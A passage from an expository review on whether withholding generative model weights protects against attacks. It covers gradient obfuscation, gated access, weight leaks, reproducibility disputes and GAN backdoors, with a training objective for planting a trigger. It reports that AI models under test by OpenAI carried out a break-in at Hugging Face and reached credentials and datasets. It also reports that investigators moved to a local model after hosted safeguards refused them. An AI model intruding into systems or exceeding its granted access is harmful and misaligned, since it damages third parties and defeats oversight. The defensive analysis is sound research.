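| VAE with total-correlation penalty | Mild | Up to 13% | Up to 35% |
| β-VAE | Mild | About none | Up to 78% |
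| Masked autoencoder, which has no randomness in its codes | Mild | About none | None |

GRILL helped most on NVAE, the model with the most ill-conditioned layers, as the explanation predicts. Ramanaik and colleagues also found that, on NVAE and DiffAE, gradients stayed close to zero during the standard attacks but were much larger during GRILL. But GRILL also did better on one model with only mild ill-conditioning, so avoiding vanishing gradients may not be the only reason for its success.

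The last column shows that the HMC correction gives some real protection even against an attacker who knows about it, since attacks on protected models did less damage overall than attacks on unprotected ones. But on NVAE, GRILL caused up to twice as much distortion as the best standard attack, so part of the correction's apparent success had come from hindering the attack's search.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave this problem its usual name in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). A defence obfuscates gradients when it makes them useless to a standard attack but leaves the underlying weakness in place. Barrett and colleagues cite that paper in arguing for proofs, because defences that looked promising in tests later failed against better attacks.

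An attacker who adapts to a defence can usually recover a useful gradient. If a rounding step has no useful gradient, the attacker can leave it out of the gradient calculation, as Madden and colleagues did with compression programs. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. If one layer shrinks the gradient signal, the attacker can take it from another layer, as GRILL does.

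### Does the lesson apply to hidden weights?

All of these repairs require a copy of the model. An attacker without the weights cannot skip a layer or read the signal at an earlier one, and so cannot run GRILL. Withholding weights is therefore a more serious obstacle than obfuscating gradients, and the failure of obfuscation does not prove that withholding will fail.

Withholding a model's internals and obfuscating its gradients both leave the model as fragile as before. The damaging change to the input still exists, and an attacker may find it through queries or a surrogate model. Queries may even get past some obfuscated gradients, because an attacker who measures how the output changes can take steps large enough to cross a flat region where a standard white-box attack would stall. None of the studies of robust VAEs described here tested query attacks, so this remains a prediction.

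Secrecy can also mislead the owner about how robust the model is. If outsiders attack a hidden model and fail, the model may be robust, or the attackers may have failed because they lacked its gradients. Outsiders cannot run the white-box test needed to find out, so the owner has to run it, using a method at least as strong as GRILL.

Lee and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing robust training and secrecy together. The protective tools used public models and had no access to SRL-VAE. An attacker would be in the same position if a company retrained a public encoder and kept the new weights private. The results suggest that combining the two methods can work well, at least against existing tools.

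The results don't show how much of the protection came from each part. The originality loss kept the two encoders closely related, and attacks often transfer between closely related models, so robust training probably accounts for a good share of the protection. Running PhotoGuard on SRL-VAE's own weights would help settle this.

### Secrecy as an extra layer

A defender of secrecy can argue that robust training is too incomplete to replace it. Barrett and colleagues' method guarantees resistance only to changes far smaller than those in a typical attack. Secrecy adds nothing to the guarantee for changes that small, but an attacker using larger changes still has to find one that does damage, and hiding the weights makes that harder. Methods without a guarantee may fail as soon as someone invents a better attack.

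Robust training and secrecy also fail for different reasons. A leak ends secrecy but leaves the model as robust as it was. A new attack method may defeat robust training, but the attacker still needs the weights to use it efficiently. A developer is therefore better off using both than either alone, as Kerckhoffs's principle allows, provided they don't neglect robust training because the weights are secret.

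A developer who keeps a model on its own servers can also retrain the encoder when researchers discover a new attack, and replace it for every user at once. If the developer has published the weights, people can go on using the old version indefinitely. Saseendran and colleagues' advice to keep testing a model after release is much more useful to a developer who can still change it.

Robust training also protects against only some of the attacks that secrecy is meant to prevent. A smooth encoder does not stop an attacker from copying a generator from its samples or from learning which records were in the training data. Differentially private training is meant to prevent the second of these attacks.

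The two layers can also conflict. The HMC correction needs the decoder wherever encoding takes place, so a compression program that ran the correction on customers' devices would have to include both networks, giving every attacker the decoder in order to protect the encoder. Running the correction on the developer's own servers would reveal no weights, but the developer would have to pay for up to 1,000 extra steps per picture.

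## Can access be limited to trusted developers?

A developer who keeps a model on private servers hides the weights from attackers, but also from people with good reasons to examine or adapt the model. There are several ways to give these people access while keeping attackers out, and they differ mainly in how much of the model the developer hands over.

### What people get, and who gets it

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a scale of six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. In a staged release, the owner makes more available over time, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released four sizes of its language model GPT-2 over nine months. People use a hosted model through a web page or chat window. Cloud access adds an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. A downloadable release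 includes the weights, and a fully open one also includes everything else, such as the training data.

An owner can limit access to approved applicants or open it to everyone, whether it offers the model as a hosted service or as a download.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that developers should let people use a model without giving them enough information to build a modified version. This takes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those rules by altering the model or making their own.

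Shevlane thinks that publishing some parts and hiding others is a poor substitute, because the published parts are either too few to run the model or enough to let people use it however they like. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could find replacements for the missing code online. Withholding only Stable Diffusion's encoder would probably have failed too, since outsiders could have trained their own.

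Shevlane is mainly concerned with harmful use, such as mass-produced disinformation, while the earlier sections cover attacks on the model itself or its training data. Both are reasons to keep the weights on the owner's servers, but some of the controls Shevlane describes do little against attacks on the model.

### From hosted queries to full release

The table lists five forms of access, from least to most exposed.

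| Form of access | What a trusted developer can do | What an outsider can do | Can the owner revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted queries | Use the model, build products on it and test it with query attacks | The same if the service is open to all; very little if it is gated | Yes |
| Hosted queries that return gradients or latent codes | Also run many white-box tests | Very little, unless a user shares a login or the results | Yes, except for results already sent |
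| Secured environment | Examine every part on the owner's machines | Nothing, unless the weights get out | Yes, except for what the visitor has learned |
| Gated release of weights | Run, attack and fine-tune the model in private | The same, once any holder leaks a copy | Legally perhaps, but not in practice |
| Full release | The same, for every part released | The same | No |

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was an early gated service. According to Shevlane, OpenAI classed some uses as generally safe, such as picking out keywords, prohibited others, such as spam, and judged sensitive cases individually. OpenAI could enforce these rules because it could see how customers used the model and block those who broke them. It could also change the rules later.

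Restricting a hosted service to approved users can stop attackers who don't need the weights. Some query attacks on StarGAN use so few queries that most query limits wouldn't prevent them, but the attacker still needs an account. Solaiman warns that approved users can share passwords or screens. The owner can still close accounts with unusual activity.

A hosted service can also return more than finished pictures. A VAE's owner might give approved researchers the latent code of each picture they submit, or the gradient of a loss they choose. Shevlane suggests that cloud interfaces could let researchers study a model's inner workings, and asks how much the interfaces could reveal before someone could rebuild the model.

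The two-pixel encoder described earlier, $z = 2a + 0.1b$, has the gradient (2, 0.1), so a single gradient query reveals both weights. In a network with many layers, each gradient combines the weights of all the layers and reveals much less about any one of them.

An attacker can use gradients without rebuilding the model. On a service that returns gradients, the 20-step attack would take 20 queries instead of 245,780. An owner should assume that anyone who receives gradients can do most of what an attacker with the weights can do, although the owner still has a record of each request.

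Returning latent codes is less dangerous, but an attacker can still use pictures paired with their codes to train a close copy.

In a secured environment, approved developers work with the weights on the owner's computers and cannot take a copy away. Shevlane describes a stricter arrangement in which a researcher sends the owner an analysis program, the owner runs it, and the researcher receives only the results.

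Even then, the owner has to check each program's output, because a program that should return a chart could hide weights in the file. Size gives large models some protection. A model with 65 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 130 gigabytes. If the owner allowed one gigabyte of output a day, copying out the whole model would take 130 days. A VAE with 50 million weights takes up only 100 megabytes, so copying it out at the same rate would take under three hours. A small encoder or discriminator therefore needs much stricter limits on output.

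### Handing over the weights

Trusted developers often want their own copy of the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) list several reasons in *Beyond Release*, including privacy for sensitive data, unrestricted fine-tuning, and assurance that the model won't change or disappear. They also note that the model's owner has little or no ability to monitor a local copy, which would help an attacker too.

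Shevlane reviews some technical ways to keep control of a model after it has left the owner's servers:

- A licence key can expire, so that the program stops working unless the owner renews it.
- Developers can train a model to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key, which they can store in trusted hardware.
- Extra weights can leave a model's behaviour unchanged but ruin its performance if someone alters them, for example by fine-tuning.
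- The owner can train a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs and release that instead, which hides the original's structure.

Shevlane calls applying structured access to local copies "an uphill struggle". These methods look even weaker against attacks on the model. Someone who holds a model that breaks when its weights are changed can still compute gradients, and none of the attacks on encoders described earlier changes the weights. A smaller replacement also has gradients, and might serve as a surrogate for attacking the original. Secure hardware would help more, provided it hid the calculations as well as the key.

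Cost can keep people from using a model even after its full release. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model with public weights, takes at least eight specialised graphics processors, which cost about US$200,000 in early 2025. Image generators can be much cheaper to run. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the first version of Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card.

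An owner can also give different access to each part of a model. A hospital might publish a GAN's generator but let researchers examine the discriminator only in a secured environment. Letting people query a hosted discriminator would be a mistake, because the attack by Hayes and colleagues needs only the discriminator's scores.

### Who counts as trusted?

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models, to approved applicants. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta invited applications from academic researchers, people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organisations, and industrial research laboratories. It would grant access case by case, under a noncommercial licence focused on research.

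These terms combine checks on a person's identity, institution and purpose with a legal promise. An identity check lets the owner exclude known offenders and gives approved recipients a reason to be careful. That reason is weaker if everyone receives an identical file, because a leaked copy can't be traced to its recipient. The owner could hide a slightly different mark in each copy, though a careful leaker might manage to remove it.

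Institutions have reputations to protect and can discipline their staff. But one approval may in practice let in a whole laboratory, and anyone there with access to the file could leak it. Requiring developers to belong to an institution also excludes capable people who work alone.

An applicant's purpose is the hardest to check. Once an applicant has downloaded the weights, the owner can rely only on what the applicant reports about their use. The operator of a hosted service can compare the stated purpose with the applicant's requests, but a researcher testing an encoder's robustness sends much the same requests as an attacker.

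In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that stores and distributes AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in to its own systems. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how the company's staff submitted records of the attack to commercial hosted models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on their own machines. A provider that knew who they were and what they were doing might have let them continue, but only if someone had vetted them before the emergency.

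A licence gives the owner grounds to act against a holder who breaks it, but it does not stop people who download a leaked copy of the model without agreeing to its terms.

### Who decides?

The model's owner usually decides who gets access, which gives companies a good deal of power. Solaiman lists concentration of power among the main objections to closed models, and notes that even a gated release leaves critical decisions to the organisation that made the model.

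Shevlane accepts that commercial interests might influence such decisions, and suggests that governments or independent civil society bodies could set the rules. Another proposal is a central repository that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use each one. It would help university laboratories that can't afford to run a secure service, but a single break-in could expose all the developers' weights.

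Shevlane also disputes the idea that publishing a model spreads power. Publication gives each person the freedom to use the model, but no say in how others use it. Those who already have power may gain the most from publication, since employers can use AI to surveil workers but workers can't use it to surveil their employers.

That reply is fair where the danger is harmful use, but it is less convincing for security flaws, because outside researchers need the freedom to test a model. An owner may also prefer to exclude the researchers most likely to find something embarrassing, so an independent body would probably make better decisions about who can test a model.

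### Two gates that failed

Meta's restrictions on access to its language model LLaMA lasted about a week. The company announced the model on 24 February 2023. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, someone posted a torrent, a file used for downloading from other people's computers, on the forum 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By 8 March, Fortune (2023) had reported that anyone could download the model and that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak.

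In a US Senate letter (2023) dated 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee on privacy and technology, questioned Meta about the leak. They asked how many researchers the company had approved, how it had vetted them, and what safeguards it had used to prevent a leak. They also asked whether it had considered offering an API or a "more limited sandbox", which would have let researchers work without downloading the weights.

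The senators acknowledged that open access helps more people find and fix vulnerabilities. But they thought developers could update and control centralised models more effectively, at least at that stage of the technology. They argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread widely, given how few protections it had.

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had already leaked the previous summer. Stability AI first offered it to researchers, who could download the weights from Hugging Face once they had access, and planned to release it to the public soon afterwards. Solaiman writes that the weights leaked 12 days after the company first provided a hosted version. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* gives a date of 17 August 2022 and reports that 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the model. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak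 "unfortunate" (Mind Matters, 2022).

The leak made little difference to Stability AI's secrecy, because the company was about to publish the weights anyway. LLaMA is a better test of restricted access, because its restrictions were supposed to last. But in both cases, approved people outside the company could already download the weights, so the company was relying on every one of them to keep the file private.

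### How the risk grows with the number of holders

A single leak makes the weights available to everyone, so a gate is only as good as its least reliable holder. Suppose that each of $n$ holders has the same chance $p$ of leaking the weights in a given year, and that their leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak in $t$ years is

$$1 - (1-p)^{nt}$$

The table uses a value of 1% for $p$. It is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true rate.

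| Holders | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance of a leak within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

If 10 developers had access, the first leak would come after about ten years on average, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. With 100 developers, it would come after about one year. Under these assumptions, restricting access can work for a few close partners but not for a whole research community.

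Better vetting can make up for a larger number of holders. If it cut each holder's risk of a leak within a year from 1% to 0.1%, 100 holders would be about as safe as 10 were before. But one careless holder can undo much of the benefit. If 99 holders each have a 0.1% risk and the last has a 20% risk, the chance of a leak within a year is about 28%, compared with about 10% if all 100 had a 0.1% risk.

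The assumption that leaks are independent also matters. If every holder stored the weights with the same cloud company, and a break-in there were the only danger, a hundred holders would be no riskier than one, because either all the copies would leak or none would. In practice, a shared host is more likely to add to the risks the holders already pose. If each of 10 holders has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, and their host has a 5% chance of a break-in that exposes the weights, the total risk for the year is about 14%.

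LLaMA leaked much sooner than a yearly risk of 1% per holder would suggest. Even with 1,000 holders, the chance of a leak in the first week would have been only about 18%. Unless Meta was unlucky, either it approved far more than 1,000 people or the typical holder was considerably more likely than 1% a year to leak the model.

### Theft from the owner

An owner who gives the weights to nobody still has to protect its own copy. A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, examined how to do this for the most capable AI models. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also estimates which methods different attackers could use, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded government operations, and defines five levels of security.

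RAND explains that model weights are worth stealing because they contain the results of large investments in data, algorithms and computing. It warned that if models improved rapidly over the following few years, developers would need to start investing in better security immediately. A small VAE for medical scans is unlikely to interest a foreign government, but the university that trained it probably spends much less on security than a large AI developer does.

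Companies that restrict access to their models can also expose their own secrets by accident. OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026) records that Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, and that it restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. The leak involved the tool's code, and the entry does not connect the two events.

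Distributing a gated model through a host creates another place from which someone could steal it. The break-in at Hugging Face, a model host, lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reported that models OpenAI was testing had carried it out. The models reached some internal datasets and service credentials, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) specifies five customer datasets, an internal database and a small set of code repositories.

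Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, and its disclosure does not report the theft of any gated model's weights. Finding no tampering does not rule out theft, because a thief can copy a file without changing it. The company disabled the credentials that the intruders had reached by replacing them, but it could not have disabled stolen weights this way.

### What an owner can do after a leak

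Removing leaked copies from the internet is slow and rarely complete. Anlatan, whose subscription service NovelAI generates stories and pictures, sent GitHub a takedown notice about pages linking to leaked copies of its software. It complained that it had twice caught the same user distributing its model and development code.

An owner with the only copy of a model can still withdraw it. Forlini reports that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype that had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, and barred its researchers from using it. Meta could not have withdrawn LLaMA in this way after its weights leaked on 3 March 2023.

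The leaked file keeps working indefinitely, but the owner can make it less useful for attacks by changing the deployed model. How much this helps depends on the attack.

Forged latent codes should stop working if the owner trains a new VAE from scratch, because the new VAE's codes will differ. Altered pictures may still work on a closely related encoder, as Madden and colleagues' file collisions did, so old attacks might still largely work after light retraining.

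Lee and colleagues' SRL-VAE suggests that a service can sometimes weaken old attacks by replacing only the model's encoder. However, they trained that encoder specifically to resist attack, and ordinary retraining might achieve much less.

Retraining does not protect the people whose records were used to train the leaked model. An attacker can run membership inference on the old weights for as long as the records remain sensitive, which for medical data may be a lifetime. Someone who stole the generator to make images can also keep using it. An owner therefore has more to lose from a leaked decoder or discriminator than from a leaked encoder, and should be more reluctant to share either one with a large group of approved developers.

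Replacing a model works best when the owner runs it. If the model is part of a program on customers' devices, every device needs an update, and everyone who has the program gets the new weights. If the owner sends a new version to the same 100 approved holders, another leak is likely in about a year at the illustrative rate of 1%.

Finally, an owner has to know about a leak to respond to it. The people who leaked LLaMA and Stable Diffusion shared them openly, but someone who steals an encoder to attack one company's service has good reason to hide the theft. An owner who depends on hidden weights could retrain regularly without waiting for evidence of theft, though this could be expensive for a large image generator.

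## What does withholding cost in openness and reproducibility?

Withholding a model's internals also hinders people who don't intend to attack it, such as those who want to rerun a published result, check a claim about its security, or build on the model. Each need requires different parts of the internals, though arguments about openness often treat these needs as one.

| Purpose | What it requires |
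|---|---|
| Repeat the training | Training code with every setting, the loss function and the training data |
| Repeat the tests on the finished model | Architecture, weights and test data |
| Check a claim of robustness | The weights of every part the attack passes through, and the code of any defence |
| Build on the model | Architecture, weights and a licence that permits it; sometimes the encoder or discriminator too |

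Someone who only doubts a paper's statistics can manage with less, namely the model's prediction and the correct answer for each test case.

### A cancer-screening paper without its code

In 2020, a team led by Google Health reported in *Nature* that its AI system had outperformed radiologists in some tests of breast cancer screening. The system classifies X-rays and is not a generative model, but the argument over its release concerned code, weights and private training data, as it would for a VAE or a GAN.

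Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that nobody could repeat the work from the written description. For two of the system's three networks, the original paper left out the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and the number of passes through the data. It also omitted the settings for the random alterations made to training pictures, which can noticeably affect a model's performance.

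Google's team had said its code depended too heavily on internal tools and hardware to release. Haibe-Kains and colleagues answered that the team could have published the code anyway, with documentation. They also suggested that the team provide a small worked example on public images, release the predictions and correct labels, and give a few independent investigators access to the data.

In a reply printed with the complaint, Google's researchers thanked the critics for noticing the missing settings, which they supplied in an addendum. They wrote that most of their code came from tools Google had already made public, and that the rest mainly moved data around Google's own computers. Any researcher could apply for access to the larger of the two datasets. The other came from an American hospital system, and Google had no right to share it.

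They had different reasons for keeping the trained model private. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, so an unregulated release could lead to misuse. The law on liability was unsettled, and development had to pay for itself. A model's weights might also expose its training data to attack.

Only the last reason involves attacks, and those are attacks on patients' privacy, not adversarial examples. It is a good reason to withhold the weights, but not the training code, which need not contain any patient's records. Haibe-Kains and colleagues proposed differential privacy, which may suit a classifier, but in the GAN experiments described earlier, settings strong enough to stop the attacks ruined the images. Releasing predictions for the test patients would have been easier and revealed little about who was in the training set.

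Studies in this field usually don't share code. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review of 371 studies, found that only 65 (17.5%) shared code or offered it on request. The share was 16% for studies published up to 2023 and 19% for later ones. Unless a paper explains why its code is missing, readers cannot tell whether the team withheld it for security or neglected to share it.

### AlphaFold 3

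Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in Nature on 8 May 2024. It is a generative diffusion model that produces the three-dimensional structures of proteins, alone or joined to DNA, drugs and other molecules. The code and weights of its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, were public. For AlphaFold 3, the developers instead published pseudocode, an outline of the program that cannot be run, and opened a website that allowed each user ten predictions a day.

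More than 1,050 scientists endorsed a protest letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, 2024). Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote it, had reviewed the AlphaFold3 paper for Nature. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes the letter's complaint that he never received the code "despite repeated requests". The AlphaFold3 website did not accept new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims. According to the letter, turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and restricted access might still prevent anyone from validating the result.

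AlphaFold 3's limit of ten predictions a day ruled out large tests, since a test on 1,000 structures would take 100 days. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that the limit later rose to 20. According to ASBMB's opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, AlphaFold 2 became popular largely because hundreds of academic groups verified it, but no outside group had verified the AlphaFold 3 paper's results.

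The journal and the developers explained the secrecy differently. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal considers "the potential implications for biosecurity" when it decides whether authors must share code. But GEN reports that John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, told the press that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks.

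The company explained the withholding by saying that the website balanced access for research against commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reprints part of a Nature report. Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs. None of these statements mentions adversarial examples or membership inference. AlphaFold 3 therefore shows how withholding reduces openness and reproducibility, but not how well it works as a defence.

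After more than 500 people had signed the letter, the developers promised to release the model within six months. On 11 November 2024, Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced the release of the code and weights for academic use. Anyone could download the code for noncommercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to request them. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues that approval took two or three days. The terms quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) restrict both the weights and the model's output to noncommercial organisations and people working on their behalf.

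This gated release addressed most of the academics' complaints about testing, but it did not help a drug company that wanted to build on the model.

### What outsiders could rebuild

Several groups trained their own versions of AlphaFold 3 from the published description. A consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University released a first version of the most open one, OpenFold3, in October 2025. Woody Sherman, who chairs the consortium's executive committee, says in the Science News article *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that some of the original developers' technical settings appear in neither the code nor the paper. He says his team did its best to replicate the model, but some differences remain.

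The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* describes a second version of OpenFold3, trained on 256 high-end graphics processors. The team made part of the training data by using an earlier open model to predict structures for 13 million protein sequences. It had also found several bugs in the first version, including one that multiplied the identification numbers of two protein chains instead of checking whether they were the same.

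The new version of OpenFold3 performed about as well as AlphaFold 3 on single molecules and several kinds of pairs, with differences mostly within statistical variation. AlphaFold 3 was still better at predicting how proteins bind small molecules and how antibodies bind their targets. Part of the gap on small molecules arose because OpenFold3 often generated a good structure among its candidates but failed to pick it. When the OpenFold Consortium announced the update in March 2026, it called antibodies a major priority for the year.

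Other groups made bolder claims. The MIT Jameel Clinic concluded that its model, Boltz-1, matched AlphaFold 3, based on the indirect evidence that it matched Chai-1, another reproduction. Developers at the Chinese company ByteDance say their model, Protenix, outperforms AlphaFold 3 on diverse tests, with the same model size and cutoff date for training data. The OpenFold3 Team included Protenix in its comparison and found that no reproduction fully matched AlphaFold 3 on every kind of molecule. For two of its three sets of tests, the team used scores that Protenix's developers had published.

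Access restrictions complicated even this comparison. The OpenFold3 Team obtained its AlphaFold 3 results through an academic collaborator. The report does not give a reason, but several contributors work for companies, which the AlphaFold 3 licence excludes.

Withholding the weights therefore delayed a close copy by up to about two years and forced several groups to repeat expensive work. Well-funded experts could still make a copy because the published description was detailed enough. However, a copy cannot establish whether the original paper was right, because if their results differ, either could be wrong.

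Building on a model requires more than running it. Outsiders adapted AlphaFold 2's code to design proteins and studied when the model fails. AlQuraishi told GEN that his group's reimplementation, after training only on alpha helices, could predict the rough shape of beta sheets, another common protein structure. He took this as a sign that the design works well on unfamiliar proteins. But Stephanie Wankowicz, the protest letter's first author, told Science News that AlphaFold 2 memorises structures it was trained on. Researchers can settle that disagreement by retraining the model on selected data, which they cannot do through a website with a daily quota.

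Five drug companies are now training OpenFold3 on their own records. Each plans to use between 4,000 and 8,000 structures of proteins paired with drug-like molecules. Such structures make up about 2% of the public data. Each company trains a copy in-house and shares the adjusted model instead of the records. A hosted service could offer this training only if the companies handed over their data.

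### Checking a claim of robustness

Rerunning a developer's own security test shows only that the result is reproducible. A weak test can be reproducible and still mislead, as the GRILL attack showed with autoencoders. Independent evaluators have to be free to try stronger attacks, which usually means computing gradients.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors with the weights can run stronger attacks, examine how a model reaches its outputs, and fine-tune it to expose behaviour that ordinary queries miss. They also want auditors to see the training code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. To limit leaks, they suggest that auditors work through a special interface or on the developer's premises, under legal agreements.

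Whether researchers need the weights to test robustness depends on what the company claims. If it claims only that outsiders will struggle to attack its service, researchers can test that directly with query and transfer attacks, as Nasery and colleagues did with three commercial image editors. A developer could then fairly argue that a test without the weights is more realistic, because real attackers don't have them either. But if the company claims that the model itself is robust, only a white-box test will do. Customers can also use the white-box result to judge what to expect if the weights leak.

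### Backdoors in downloaded generators

A hidden backdoor is harder to find from outside than a lack of robustness. *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) considers a company that downloads a trained generator because it cannot afford to train one. The supplier has planted a backdoor, so that one secret latent code, the trigger, makes the generator produce a picture the supplier chose.

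To plant the backdoor in a finished generator $G$, the attacker trains an altered version, $G^*$, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\lVert G^*(z) - G(z)\rVert_2^2\big] + \lambda\,\lVert G^*(z_{trigger}) - x_{target}\rVert_2^2$$

The first term keeps the altered generator's output close to the original's on ordinary codes. The second term makes the trigger produce the target picture. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker needs neither the training data nor the discriminator.

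Rawat and colleagues compared several ways to plant a backdoor.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds target pictures to the training data | Ordinary samples, since at least 10% of the data had to be target pictures |
| Computation bypass | Adds a second generator and a rule that switches to it when the trigger arrives | Reading the architecture |
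| TrAIL | Trains a new generator with a penalty for missing the target | A gradient search |
| ReD | Retrains an existing generator with the formula above | A gradient search |
| ReX | Adds new neurons to an existing generator and trains only those | Blocks of zeros in the weights, or in some models a gradient search |

For most tests, the target was a cartoon devil's face, which none of the generators would normally produce. The next table shows how close two kinds of inspection came to finding it in generators trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The figures are squared distances from the devil's face, so a number near zero means the inspection found it.

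| Generator | Closest of one million random samples | Closest result of a gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Not tampered with | 1,078 | 263 |
| TrAIL | 857 | 0.5 |
| ReD | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 1,078 | 363 |

A million samples contained nothing recognisable. If the backdoor responded to any code whose 128 numbers were all positive, a random code would trigger it with a probability of $2^{-128}$, or about 1 in $3 \times 10^{38}$.

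The gradient search, which needs the weights, exposed two of the three attacks in the table. It had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers supplied the exact picture to search for. A real inspector might have to guess the picture, or search for any output that looks out of place. The search failed on ReX, probably because the added neurons made the gradients vanish, but an inspector could see those neurons as a pattern in the weights.

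Large models can be backdoored too. Rawat and colleagues hid a stop sign in StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces with 26.2 million weights. The backdoor added 4.7 million weights and took less than a day on one graphics card, while training StyleGAN takes about 41 days. Ordinary faces changed by about 2% per pixel. The added weights looked normal, and a gradient search seemed to be the only way to find the stop sign.

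Someone with output-only access can collect samples but do none of the rest. Rawat and colleagues warn that the computation bypass, the crudest method in the table and the easiest to spot in the architecture, is virtually undetectable from outside. They also recommend removing possible backdoors by retraining the generator on ordinary codes until it forgets any others, which also requires the weights.

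Hosting limits how an attacker can use a backdoor. To trigger it, the attacker must choose the latent code or predict the random numbers the service will draw, and the host can prevent both. The host can also inspect a downloaded generator before offering it to customers. But customers have to trust that the host inspected it and did not plant a backdoor itself.

### Tracing a picture to its decoder

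Investigators sometimes want to know which model made a picture, for example to identify the source of a fake or settle a dispute over a competition entry. *Alteration-free and Model-agnostic Origin Attribution of Generated Images* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents RONAN, a method that does this without a watermark. RONAN searches for an input that makes the suspected model reproduce the picture. A model should reproduce its own pictures almost exactly and other pictures less well. RONAN recognised 95.7% of a model's own pictures, on average, and wrongly attributed about 5% of other pictures to the model.

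It fails on modern image generators. When Wang, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?*, tried RONAN on versions of Stable Diffusion and a similar model, Kandinsky, it was right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Their replacement, LatentTracer, ignores the denoiser and searches only for a latent code that makes the decoder reproduce the picture:

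$$\min_{z} L(D(z), x)$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $x$ is the picture and $L$ is the distance between two pictures. The search starts from the encoder's code for the picture, which was about 100 times closer to the true code than a random start. It then follows the decoder's gradients for 100 steps, which took about 22 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5. LatentTracer attributes the picture to the model if the remaining error is below a threshold. The threshold is based on 100 pictures known to come from the model and, by the researchers' formula, is about 3.2 standard deviations above their average error.

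LatentTracer was 93.4% accurate at telling one model's pictures from another's, and 97.9% accurate at telling them from real photographs. It wrongly attributed 81 of 500 SDXL pictures to Stable Diffusion 1.4, too many for the result to prove much in court by itself. It also cannot distinguish between models that share an autoencoder, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5.

If the owner of a model withholds its decoder, only the owner can trace pictures back to the model. Anyone else, including a newspaper or an expert for the other side in a lawsuit, needs the owner to run the test. This reduces accountability, because the owner may not want to learn that its model made an illegal picture.

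Publishing the decoder also weakens the evidence by making it easier to pass off a real photograph as a fake. One test of LatentTracer needed generated pictures that resembled real ones, so it used real photographs that had been run through Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder. LatentTracer attributed the results to the model. Anyone with the public autoencoder could do the same to a genuine photograph and then claim it was generated. With a private autoencoder, a forger would have to run the photograph through the company's own editor and get it back almost unchanged.

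The search is also nearly the same as Chen and colleagues' white-box attack for membership inference. A developer would find it hard to let the public trace pictures through a decoder without also letting people test whether particular records were used to train it.

### How much risk does publication add?

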